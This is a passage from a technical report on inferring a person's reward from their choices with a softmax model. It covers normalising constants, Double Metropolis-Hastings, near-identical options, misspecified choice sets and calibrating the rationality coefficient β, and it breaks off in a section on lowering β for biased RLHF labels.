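| without Z(θ) | 0.488 | 0.024 | 0.488 |

Without the factor 1/Z(θ), "wants both" ties with "wants A", although the partner left B behind. The odds between "wants A" and "wants B" stay at 20 to 1 because both hypotheses have the same Z(θ), but Z(θ) is 6.6 times as large under "wants both". The error compounds because the likelihood contains one such factor for every observed trajectory. After three trajectories, leaving these factors out would multiply the odds of "wants both" against "wants A" by about 290.

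### Why continuous problems are doubly intractable

With three routes, Z(θ) is a sum of three terms. A robot arm can move along a continuum of trajectories, so the sum becomes an integral:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β R(τ′; θ)) dτ′

If the reward hypotheses are also continuous, for instance because θ is a list of weights, Bayes' rule needs a second integral around the first:

P(θ | τ) = [exp(β R(τ; θ)) P(θ) / Z(θ)] / ∫ [exp(β R(τ; θ′)) P(θ′) / Z(θ′)] dθ′

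Every value of θ′ in the outer integral requires its own integral over trajectories, so statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Discrete problems can be just as hard. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) gives the example of 300 particles with two possible states each, which have more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations. A route with 300 two-way choices has the same number of alternatives.

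A standard method called Metropolis-Hastings sampling takes care of the outer integral. The sampler holds a current value θ, proposes a nearby value θ′, and moves there with probability min(1, P(θ′ | data) / P(θ | data)). Otherwise it stays where it is. Over many rounds, the values it visits approximate a sample from the posterior, which also makes the method useful when θ has many components. The outer integral is the same for θ and θ′, so it cancels in the ratio. For K trajectories that are independent given θ, what remains is

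[P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β Σᵢ [R(τᵢ; θ′) − R(τᵢ; θ)]) × [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]^K

The last factor still contains the integral over trajectories, and the observer has to do something about it.

### Ignoring Z, sampling it or taking the maximum

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, sort earlier robotics methods into three groups: those that ignore Z(θ), those that estimate it from sampled trajectories, and those that replace it with its largest term. They compare the three on a deliberately small problem. A robot can hold a cup at any angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical), and a person shows it one angle. The reward is

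r(s, θ) = −5 cos θ × (s + 1) − sin θ × (π/2 − s)

The robot considers two hypotheses and starts with equal belief in each. If θ = 0, the reward is −5(s + 1) and the person wants the cup horizontal. If θ = π/2, the reward is −(π/2 − s) and the person wants it vertical.

Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal. At β = 1, the formulas give these beliefs that the person wants it that way:

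| Treatment of Z(θ) | Belief in "horizontal" |
|---|---|
| exact integral | 0.95 |
| ignored | 0.03 |
| replaced by the maximum | 0.83 |

Ignoring Z(θ) causes a serious error here because the "horizontal" reward contains a constant of −5. The constant is the same at every angle, so it cannot affect the person's choice, and the exact calculation cancels it. Without Z(θ), the constant decides the result, because every angle earns less under "horizontal" than any angle earns under "vertical". As β grows, the robot becomes certain of "vertical" whatever the person shows it. *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hoegerman, 2024) illustrates the same failure with a person teaching a robot arm to push a box to a goal. A robot that ignores Z(θ) may conclude that the person wants the box pushed as far as possible, and knock it off the table.

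The observer can safely ignore Z(θ) when it has the same value under every hypothesis. For rewards of the form θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is a vector of trajectory features and θ has length one, this happens when the feature vectors of the possible trajectories are spread the same way in every direction from zero. Hoegerman and Losey state that it happens exactly when these vectors form a sphere centred on zero, but the vectors must also cover the sphere evenly, because a hypothesis that points towards a crowded side has a larger Z(θ). An evenly filled ball centred on zero would also work. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. For example, a trajectory that keeps a cup low and level may have features near zero, while one that lifts and tilts it may have features near one.

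The sampling method draws N trajectories uniformly at random and averages them:

Z_mean(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(β R(τᵢ; θ))

As the number of samples grows, this average times the volume of the trajectory space approaches the true integral. The volume does not depend on θ, so it cancels. The observer must know which trajectories are possible, and enough samples must land near the best ones. In the cup problem at β = 5, most of Z(0) comes from angles close to horizontal, where exp(β R) falls to about a third of its peak within 0.04 radians. Ten uniform samples all miss that strip 77% of the time. In the two-item example, a sample that missed "fetch A then B" would give a belief of 0.635, 0.032 and 0.333.

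Choosing better samples reduces this problem. One approximation that Jeon and colleagues list from earlier work is importance sampling, which samples promising trajectories more often and then corrects for the oversampling. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) proposes a way to generate and weight trajectories so that estimating Z(θ) does not require all of them.

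Replacing Z(θ) with its largest term avoids the need to sample:

Z_max(θ) = max_τ′ exp(β R(τ′; θ))

This scores a trajectory by how far it falls short of the best one. In the two-item example, it gives 0.844, 0.042 and 0.114, close to the exact belief. Hoegerman and Losey prove that its error goes to zero as β grows. In the cup problem, they found that sampling with ten trajectories was more accurate than using the maximum at β = 0.5, but less accurate at β = 5.

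Their proof, though, approximates the integral by a finite sum, and in a continuous space the maximum also does not account for how sharply the reward peaks. If the person holds the cup at 15 degrees from horizontal, the reward is 1.31 below its best value under each hypothesis, so the maximum method gives a belief of 0.5 at any β. The exact belief in "horizontal" is 0.80 at β = 1 and approaches 0.83 as β grows. The reward for a horizontal cup drops off five times as fast with angle, so fewer angles have rewards near the best value, which makes the chosen angle more probable under that hypothesis. The error affects a narrower range of angles as β grows, though.

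### Double Metropolis-Hastings

Hoegerman and Losey's own proposal borrows a method from spatial statistics that removes Z(θ) from the calculation. The trick is to invent a trajectory. For one observed trajectory τ, the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a starting θ from the prior.
2. Propose a nearby value θ′.
3. Generate a synthetic trajectory x that a partner with reward θ′ might produce. Start from the observed trajectory and repeatedly suggest a small random change x′, accepting it with probability min(1, exp(β[R(x′; θ′) − R(x; θ′)])). Keep the result after m rounds.
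4. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a), where

   a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β[R(τ; θ′) − R(τ; θ)]) × exp(β[R(x; θ) − R(x; θ′)])

5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, use the visited values of θ as a sample from the belief.

The name comes from running one Metropolis-Hastings sampler, over trajectories, inside another over rewards. Step 3 needs no normaliser because it compares two trajectories under the same θ′. Step 4 needs none because a is a ratio of four likelihoods and two priors:

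a = P(θ′) P(τ | θ′) P(x | θ) / [P(θ) P(τ | θ) P(x | θ′)]

Z(θ) and Z(θ′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. The synthetic trajectory x takes the place of the comparison set. If θ′ assigns high rewards to every trajectory, x also earns a high reward under θ′, and the last factor removes the advantage this gives θ′.

In the two-item example, suppose the sampler is at "wants A" and proposes "wants both". The observed route earns 2 under each, so the middle factor is 1. A partner who wants both would fetch A alone with probability 0.107, in which case the last factor is also 1. Either of the other routes earns 3 more under "wants both" than under "wants A", which makes the last factor e⁻³, or 0.05. The average chance of accepting the move is therefore 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.05 = 0.151. The sampler always accepts the reverse move, so it spends 0.151 times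 as long at "wants both" as at "wants A". The exact posteriors, 0.126 and 0.833, have the same ratio.

If x is an exact draw from the softmax, as this calculation assumes, the method is called the exchange algorithm and its samples converge to the true posterior. Exact draws are usually impossible or take too much computation, so Double Metropolis-Hastings uses an approximate one. Hoegerman and Losey describe their approach as learning the reward asymptotically, but Haran and colleagues class the algorithm as asymptotically inexact. Park and Haran (2017) explain in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* that the balance between forward and reverse moves holds only if the number of inner rounds m goes to infinity. Running the outer sampler for longer does not correct the error from using too few inner rounds, and the usual convergence checks do not detect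 it.

When there are several demonstrations, an implementation should also draw a synthetic trajectory for each one, because the exchange argument requires a synthetic dataset as large as the real one. Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode instead draws a single trajectory per proposal and counts it once per demonstration, which gives a different answer even when the draw is exact. For example, with three observations of "fetch A", equal priors, and "wants A" and "wants both" as the only hypotheses, the correct probability of "wants both" is 0.003. Three separate draws reproduce this value, but one draw counted three times gives 0.096.

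Another approach is to learn the posterior directly. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) fits an approximate distribution over goals given a trajectory, because the normaliser is difficult to estimate.

### Simulations and a user study

Hoegerman and Losey compared the four treatments in three simulated robot tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. Each task had two reward features, such as how far the box moved and how far the arm travelled. For each task they simulated 100 people with randomly chosen reward weights, at β = 5 (noisy) and at β = 25 (almost always optimal). Each simulated person gave three demonstrations. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the robot's average estimate.

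Ignoring Z(θ) gave the largest error in every task, and Double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest. In the pushing task with noisy people, Double Metropolis-Hastings was clearly more accurate than ignoring Z(θ) (t(99) = 7.8), using the maximum (3.7) or sampling (3.0). The simulated people chose their demonstrations from the same softmax that the robot assumed, so the results compare ways of computing the model and don't test whether it fits real people. On the cup problem, Double Metropolis-Hastings took only 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of iterations.

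In the user study, ten people physically corrected a robot arm as it moved. They taught it to press a button while avoiding an obstacle, to offer someone coffee and then withdraw, and to push a box. Each task had three or four reward features, and each participant taught three sets of weights per task. Participants first watched the ideal motion, so the researchers knew which weights each person was trying to convey.

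A series of corrections raises an extra question about alternatives, because each correction may build on the last. Hoegerman and Losey therefore also tried a model that scores the whole series together:

R(τ₁, …, τ_K; θ) = Σᵢ R(τᵢ; θ) − Σᵢ ‖τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁‖²

The second term penalises large jumps between successive corrections, and the normaliser now covers entire series of corrections. Treating the corrections as connected reduced the error (F(1, 29) = 10.1). In that version, Double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error than each alternative, and the robot's resulting motion was also closer to the ideal (p < .001 for each comparison). This is better evidence than the simulations, since real people produced the corrections. But there were only ten participants, and they were copying a goal they had just seen.

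### Near-identical options

Even an exact Z(θ) depends on how the observer counts the alternatives. Suppose the partner can reach A by passing a table on the left or on the right, and doesn't care which. If the observer lists these as separate routes, "fetch A" contributes two terms to the softmax instead of one, and its total probability rises under every hypothesis. Under "wants A" it goes from 0.705 to 0.827, and under "wants both" from 0.107 to 0.193. The belief after the partner fetches A and stops changes too:

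| Routes the observer counts | wants A | wants B | wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original three | 0.833 | 0.041 | 0.126 |
| two versions of "fetch A" | 0.761 | 0.062 | 0.177 |
| ten versions of "fetch A" | 0.542 | 0.151 | 0.307 |
| ten versions of "fetch A then B" | 0.899 | 0.045 | 0.056 |

The partner is the same in every row. Adding copies of a rejected route strengthens the inference, while adding copies of the observed route weakens it, because a partner would then often take some version of that route whatever they wanted. This problem occurs throughout a continuous trajectory space, since some trajectories have many close neighbours and others, such as one that squeezes between two obstacles, have few.

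Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction that divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(τ; θ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

s(τ, τ′) = exp(−‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖² / 2σ²)

Here φ(τ) is a vector of features, and s is close to 1 for trajectories with similar features and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. Ten identical versions of "fetch A" each get a tenth of the weight, which restores the original belief of 0.833, 0.041 and 0.126 if the other routes are dissimilar enough. In a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral.

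The bandwidth σ determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose it by maximising Σ_τ log Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′) over a sample of trajectories, with s scaled by 1/(σ√2π). An implementation should leave each trajectory out of its own inner sum. Otherwise the score grows without limit as σ approaches zero, and at σ = 0 the correction affects only trajectories with exactly the same features.

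An online experiment with 77 usable participants tested the model on people's choices. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to its right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The softmax predicts that only 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected model predicts 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < .05) but not from the corrected one (p = .4). With so few people, the second result does not rule out a moderate effect of the extra paths. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

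In a simulated grid world with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when the observer used the model that had generated the behaviour. The correction therefore helps only to the extent that people group similar options.

Bobu and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a mug. They estimated the normaliser separately from each of ten random sets of trajectories and measured how much the resulting beliefs disagreed. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, the correction made beliefs from a single demonstration more consistent when each set had 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but made no difference with 300 or 1,000. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the plain softmax gave more consistent beliefs than the correction. More consistent beliefs are not necessarily more accurate, and they could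 not measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true reward weights.

If some actions are exactly equivalent, the observer can merge them before computing anything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) does this with block placements that differ only by a shift or rotation of the whole structure. Either remedy assumes that the partner chooses between kinds of route. A partner who errs at every step, like someone wandering through a crowd, really will end up more often on the kind of route that has more versions, so the observer should keep those versions separate.

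### When the assumed choice set is wrong

So far, this report has assumed that the observer knows what the partner could have done. That is true when the partner compares two clips, because the observer showed the partner both, but in a demonstration the observer has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

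The mistake is obvious if the partner does something the robot thought impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on safe behaviour. They studied the harder case, in which the partner's choice is also in the set the robot assumed. Their simulations used four grids, each with a goal and patches of lava, and a reward that depended on lava, the goal and the time taken. For each kind of error they generated 24 random pairs of choice sets. The simulated partner always chose the best trajectory in their own set, and the robot updated its belief with a softmax over the set it assumed. Regret is the true return the robot loses by planning with this belief instead of the one it would have reached with the correct set. It is negative when the error increases the return.

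| Who has the best option in their set | The observer's set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| partner and observer | is too small | 0.04 |
| partner and observer | is too large | −0.04 |
| partner and observer | omits some real options and adds false ones | −0.001 |
| observer only | is too large | 0.228 |
| observer only | omits some real options and adds false ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the errors often did not make the robot's plan worse. When the partner could take the best option, the errors also did little harm on average. The values 0.04 and −0.04 are exact opposites because swapping the partner's set with the observer's reverses the sign of the regret if the partner would make the same choice from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. This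 condition does not hold if, for example, an engineer always overestimates people's abilities.

Serious harm occurred when the partner could not take the best option and the robot also overlooked some of the partner's poor ones. In one example, the partner had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot had not considered the other route, so the partner's choice looked like the longest available route and the one with the most lava. The robot concluded that the partner liked both lava and long routes, which is the opposite of the truth. The mean of 2.059 comes largely from a few such cases, the worst of which was 24.7.

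Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since it is more likely to include the partner's poor options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick and cannot make it do what they want. If someone tries to carry coffee upright but spills most of it, a robot that assumes every motion was possible will infer that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly rational person, assuming too many options can at worst make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while assuming too few can at worst leave its prior unchanged.

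The two papers' results also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies that a set that is too large makes the robot overconfident, while in Freedman and colleagues' simulations the robot tended to be underconfident when both sets contained the best option. Either can happen with a softmax. Adding a route that would have been much better under some hypothesis makes the robot more confident, while adding near-copies of the observed route makes it less confident, as the ten versions of "fetch A" did.

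The choice between large and small sets of alternatives depends mainly on whether the partner can do what they want. If they can, Freedman and colleagues' results suggest that extra options do little harm. If the partner has a disability, an awkward control interface or little practice, including options they can't carry out makes their limitations look like preferences. Waiting for the partner to reveal their limits takes too long, because people try to show their best. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person with β = 5 can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse motion in 50 demonstrations.

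They generate the alternatives from the demonstrations instead, assuming that the person could also have done something similar or simpler. Their algorithm adds small random deformations of each demonstration, versions that need fewer joystick inputs, and versions whose inputs change less. In a study with ten students, who each gave three to five demonstrations per task, this recovered the intended reward more accurately than assuming that every motion was possible. It also did better than using random deformations alone. The researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate the desired motion, which is when a small set of alternatives should help most.

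An observer who is unsure what the partner can do does not have to commit to one set. It can average the likelihood over the possible choice sets C, weighted by how probable each one is:

P(τ | θ) = Σ_C P(C) P(τ | θ, C)

In the two-item example, the partner may be able to carry only one item. If the observer knew this, its belief after "fetch A" would be 0.635 for "wants A", 0.032 for "wants B" and 0.333 for "wants both", because leaving B behind would no longer count against wanting both. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner can carry only one item, whatever they want, these probabilities become 0.706, 0.035 and 0.258.

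## Setting the assumed noise in the partner's choices

The choice set determines which routes the observer compares with the partner's. The rationality coefficient β determines how much a difference in return counts in that comparison. In the two-item example with equal priors, the belief after the partner fetches A and stops depends on β as follows. The last column adds up the two hypotheses under which the partner wants B:

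| β | wants A | wants B | wants both | B is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.246 | 0.304 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.041 | 0.126 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0000003 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Every row uses the same single observation. At β = 0 the observer keeps its prior, while at β = 5 it treats the abandoned item as near proof that the partner doesn't want B.

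### β and the units of reward

Observed behaviour does not determine β and the size of the rewards separately, because the softmax uses only their product. If a wanted item is worth 6 instead of 3, the penalty for each item fetched is 2 instead of 1, and β is 0.5 instead of 1, every route keeps the same probability. The meaning of a β value therefore depends on the units of the return. A β of 1 for returns in minutes is equivalent to a β of 1/60 for returns in seconds. An engineer who measures in seconds but copies β = 1 from a paper that used minutes assumes a partner 60 times as sensitive to lost time as the paper did.

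The two-item example avoids the problem because it fixes the values 3 and 1 in advance. When the reward weights are unknown, the observer needs another convention for setting the scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is usually set to 1. The learned rewards can then grow as large as needed to fit the data. Ghosal and colleagues instead scale every reward vector to length one, so that β alone expresses how strongly the person responds to reward. A reward component with a known value, such as a payment, can also fix the scale.

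The scale of the partner's reward matters when the observer weighs that reward against a penalty of its own, such as the delay from asking a question, but not when the observer only wants to know which route is best for the partner.

### Calibrating on a known reward

The most direct way to measure β is to watch the partner pursue a reward that the observer already knows. Call this reward θ₀, and let cᵢ be the partner's i-th choice. The maximum-likelihood estimate that Ghosal and colleagues use is, for several choices,

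β̂ = argmax_β Σᵢ [β R(cᵢ; θ₀) − log Σ_c exp(β R(c; θ₀))]

where the inner sum runs over the options available for that choice. Setting the derivative to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which the model's average return equals the partner's actual average return.

Suppose someone agrees to act as if they want only A, and makes 20 trips. They fetch A alone 14 times, B alone once and both items 5 times, which earns an average of 1.6 per trip. A softmax with β = 1 would average 1.635, so the estimate of β is slightly below 1, at 0.93. Its approximate standard error is 0.32, so even 20 trips give only a rough estimate. Very short calibrations can fail altogether, because a partner with β = 1 has a 17% chance of making the best choice five times in a row, and the formula would then return an infinite β. An implementation needs an upper limit on β or a prior to prevent this.

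Calibration also requires the person to temporarily adopt someone else's reward, which is easy when the reward is a score on a screen but hard when it concerns, for example, how close a robot should come to their face.

### Tests of calibration

In Ghosal and colleagues' main experiments, simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the observer kept a belief over 1,000 such functions. The people gave demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or "e-stops", in which a person chooses when to halt the robot's planned trajectory. For each kind of feedback, the observer estimated β from five queries on each of four known rewards. It then used five new queries to infer an unknown reward.

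The observer planned with the average reward under its belief, and the researchers measured the plan's normalised regret. A regret of 0 means the plan earned as much true reward as the best plan, and 1 means it earned no more than acting at random.

When the simulated people were noisier than β = 1, the calibrated observer had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1. Its regret was nearly as low as that of an observer that knew the true β, because its estimates of β were off by only about 0.05 on average for each kind of feedback. When the people were less noisy than β = 1, assuming β = 1 worked about as well as calibrating.

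In the next experiments, the simulated people had systematic biases. Myopic people discounted later rewards too heavily, people with an "extremal" bias paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and optimists or pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Each person chose by a softmax over these distorted values, so no single β described their choices exactly. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. When people were both myopic and extremal, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the experiment does not show whether the exact model did better than the fitted β.

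Optimism was harder to correct because the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value measured on the calibration rewards transferred poorly. Strong optimism also made the person's behaviour about equally far from the softmax behaviour for every candidate reward, so the observer could not identify the true one. Extreme myopia caused the same identification problem, even though a softmax fit the myopic behaviour well. A good fit during calibration therefore does not guarantee that the observer can recover the reward.

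β affects which question an observer should ask, as well as how it should read the answer. When the simulated people had the same β for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative if β was high and comparisons were more informative if it was low. A noisy person who can choose any trajectory will often choose one that reveals little, while a comparison can leave out the uninformative options. People may also be much better at one kind of feedback than another, which is a reason to calibrate each kind separately. In one test the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops. An observer that assumed 1 throughout did worse mainly because it chose its queries badly. In another test the observer assumed 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and misreading the answers then did more of the damage.

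In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards displayed on the screen. They demonstrated with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β to the same person's feedback on the other four. Compared with β = 1, the fitted value improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and improved it more clearly when the observer could choose between the two kinds of query (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost optimally.

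These results support calibrating β for hard kinds of feedback, but the 35 trials come from only seven people, so they are not independent. Calibration and testing also used the same grid and controls, so the study does not show that a person's β carries over to a different task.

### Why overestimating β did more harm

Ghosal and colleagues recommend that an observer without a good estimate of β guess a low value. One of their reasons is that the partner's mistakes quickly become improbable under the true reward as β grows. If the partner picks an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg).

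In the two-item example, suppose the partner wants both items but stops after A by mistake. An observer then favours "wants A" over "wants both" by 1.5 to 1 if it assumes β = 0.2, by 6.6 to 1 if it assumes β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 if it assumes β = 5. If the partner fetches both items on the next trip, the odds fall to 2.2 to 1 at β = 1 and 146 to 1 at β = 5. A second such trip makes them roughly even in both cases. The observer that assumes β = 5 recovers after about as many trips as the one that assumes β = 1, but until then it acts with near certainty on the wrong hypothesis.

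The argument that a low guess is safe has a gap, however. Proposition 1 in the paper claims that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. The printed proof compares exp(β R) across reward functions and omits the normaliser. Take two options worth 1 and 0.9 under the true reward, and 1 and 0 under another. The person chooses the first option, which is optimal under both:

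| Assumed β | Likelihood under the true reward | Likelihood under the other | Belief in the other, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.953 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.578 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The wrong reward is more likely at every positive, finite β, because it makes the alternative look worse. Scaling both rewards to length one does not help. The error also grows with repetition. After ten such choices, the odds for the wrong reward reach 27 to 1 if the observer assumes β = 1. When someone reliably picks the better of two nearly equal options, an observer who expects noise infers that the person sees a large difference between them.

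The table is also a counterexample to Proposition 2, the claim that the observer becomes more confident as β increases. In the table, confidence rises until β is about 3 and then falls back to nothing. The proof covers only the extremes, β = 0 and β going to infinity.

A low guess for β limits the damage from the partner's mistakes, although it can mislead the observer about how much the partner cares. With N options, an optimal choice has a probability of at least 1/N under the true reward at any β, so a single optimal choice can never shift the odds against the true reward by more than N to 1. A single mistake has no such limit, because the shift can grow as fast as exp(βg), where g is the reward lost by the mistake.

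Using regret as the measure also makes low guesses of β look better. When β is underestimated, the belief stays spread over many reward vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short one. Shortening a reward vector doesn't change which route is best, so it adds nothing to regret. Ghosal and colleagues report in their appendix that underestimating β increased the squared error in the inferred reward values. They attribute this to constant shifts in the reward, but the shortening would also increase the error.

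With enough data, the direction of the error may not matter. According to a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an observer that assumes the wrong β for a softmax partner still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes the same robustness for the soft-value model. Because of the scale ambiguity, the learned reward grows or shrinks to make up for the wrong β. This requires that the observer know the partner's policy completely and that the learned reward can take any size. The gridworld observers had five queries and reward vectors of fixed length, so they could not compensate this way.

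### Treating β as another unknown

Without a calibration task, the observer can infer β and the reward together. It starts with a prior over both and updates a joint belief:

b(θ, β) ∝ P(τ | θ, β) P(θ) P(β)

Summing or integrating this over β gives the belief about the reward alone.

Suppose β could be 0.2, 1 or 5 with equal probability. After the partner fetches A and stops, the probability that they want B is 0.237. The three values of β remain almost equally likely, at 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36, because one choice is weak evidence of how consistent someone is. If the partner does the same on two more trips, the probability of β = 5 rises to 0.68 and the probability that they want B falls to 0.026.

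The observer must keep β in its belief between trips. If it averages over β separately for each trip and multiplies the results, it gets 0.008 instead of 0.026. This treats the partner as having a new, unrelated β on each trip, which makes the three trips seem more independent than they are.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) has robots jointly infer the reward weights and skill of the people they watch. The model uses soft values and a uniform prior over both. (The paper's β is a temperature, the inverse of the β used here, so a high value means a noisy person.) One version of the method updates a belief over a fixed list of weight and skill combinations, which is quick but can fail if nothing on the list resembles the person. The other searches a continuous range for the combination that best explains the behaviour.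 In simulation, joint inference had errors about two orders of magnitude smaller on average than inference with incorrect assumptions about the person's preferences and skill.

This approach needs several trajectories from the same partner but no known reward. It does not remove the scale ambiguity, because doubling all the weights along with the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues restrict each weight to a range from zero to some maximum, but within that range the prior, not the data, determines how much of the effect is attributed to strong preferences and how much to high skill. As with Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal model, a low inferred β can also mean that a hypothesis is missing.

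### Letting β vary between people, states and queries

When several people share a goal, each can have their own β. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*) learn one reward function from several experts' comparisons, along with a coefficient for each expert. An expert with a coefficient near zero has little influence, and if the coefficient is negative, the method reverses that expert's preferences.

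Negative coefficients add another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit three reliable experts and one adversary exactly as well as one reliable expert and three adversaries. Setting the largest coefficient to size one fixes the scale but not the sign. Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign by starting with equal trust in all the experts and a reward of zero everywhere, so that the majority determines the direction of the first update. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, this method always found the correct direction, compared with 36% of runs that started from a large random reward. It never found the correct direction with one reliable expert and three adversaries.

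Their proof that the data determine everything else requires experts to judge some of the same pairs. In their simulations, each expert judged separate pairs, and only the shared reward model connected them. An observer with a single partner has no majority to consult, so it should normally restrict β to positive values.

β could also depend on where the partner is, since people are clumsier on ice than on a pavement. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), which gives

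P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(Σₛ β(s) r(s; θ))

where the sum runs over the states the trajectory visits. One person's behaviour reveals only the product β(s) r(s; θ), so the method needs data from several people who share a reward but find different states difficult. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small gridworld, but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

The formula can also predict that the partner will prefer a costlier route because β is lower there. Suppose crossing an icy patch costs 10 and walking around it costs 5, with β = 0.1 on the ice and 1 elsewhere. The exponents are −1 and −5, so the model predicts that the partner will cross the ice 98% of the time. The low β was meant to represent clumsy movement on the ice, but it also reduces the weight of the ice's cost in the choice of route. A softmax over single actions with β(s) Q\*(s, a; θ) avoids this.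 The partner then decides on firm ground with β = 1 and crosses less than 1% of the time, but moves erratically once on the ice.

The most fine-grained option gives every query its own β. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that people may split evenly between two options either because the options are about equally good or because the important difference is hard to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. We cannot distinguish these cases from choices alone, because choices again reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward.

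If β is the same for all queries, ignoring it only rescales the reward. If it varies, the ranking itself can come out wrong, as a version of Xing's three-item example shows. Let A, B and C be worth 2, 1 and 0, with these values of β:

| Comparison | Difference in reward | β | Better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

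In each pair, the better item wins most of the comparisons. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons overall than A, because its advantage over C is easy to see. A softmax with a constant β therefore wrongly ranks B first, and more data of the same kind will not correct the ranking.

An observer needs data besides the choices to estimate β for each query. In a perceptual task that Xing analysed, response times gave information about how much the options differed that the choices did not. Lower attention reduces β, which also slows learning. The number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows as 1/β², so halving β quadruples it.

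### Lowering β where cognitive bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as the extra source of information. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on people's comparisons of two responses and then trains a language model to score well on it. Their method asks a second language model, the judge, how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. It then sets

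β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

where D is the judge's estimate between 0 and 1, c is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and c = 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. The judge rates the response the person chose, not just the question. Someone who avoids a common trap therefore keeps a high β.

To see why this can work, consider a question with three biased labels and one correct label. Let x be the reward model's score for the correct response minus its score for the biased one, and let β_c and β_b be the coefficients for correct and biased choices. The training loss for this question is

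−log σ(β_c x) − 3 log σ(−β_b x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

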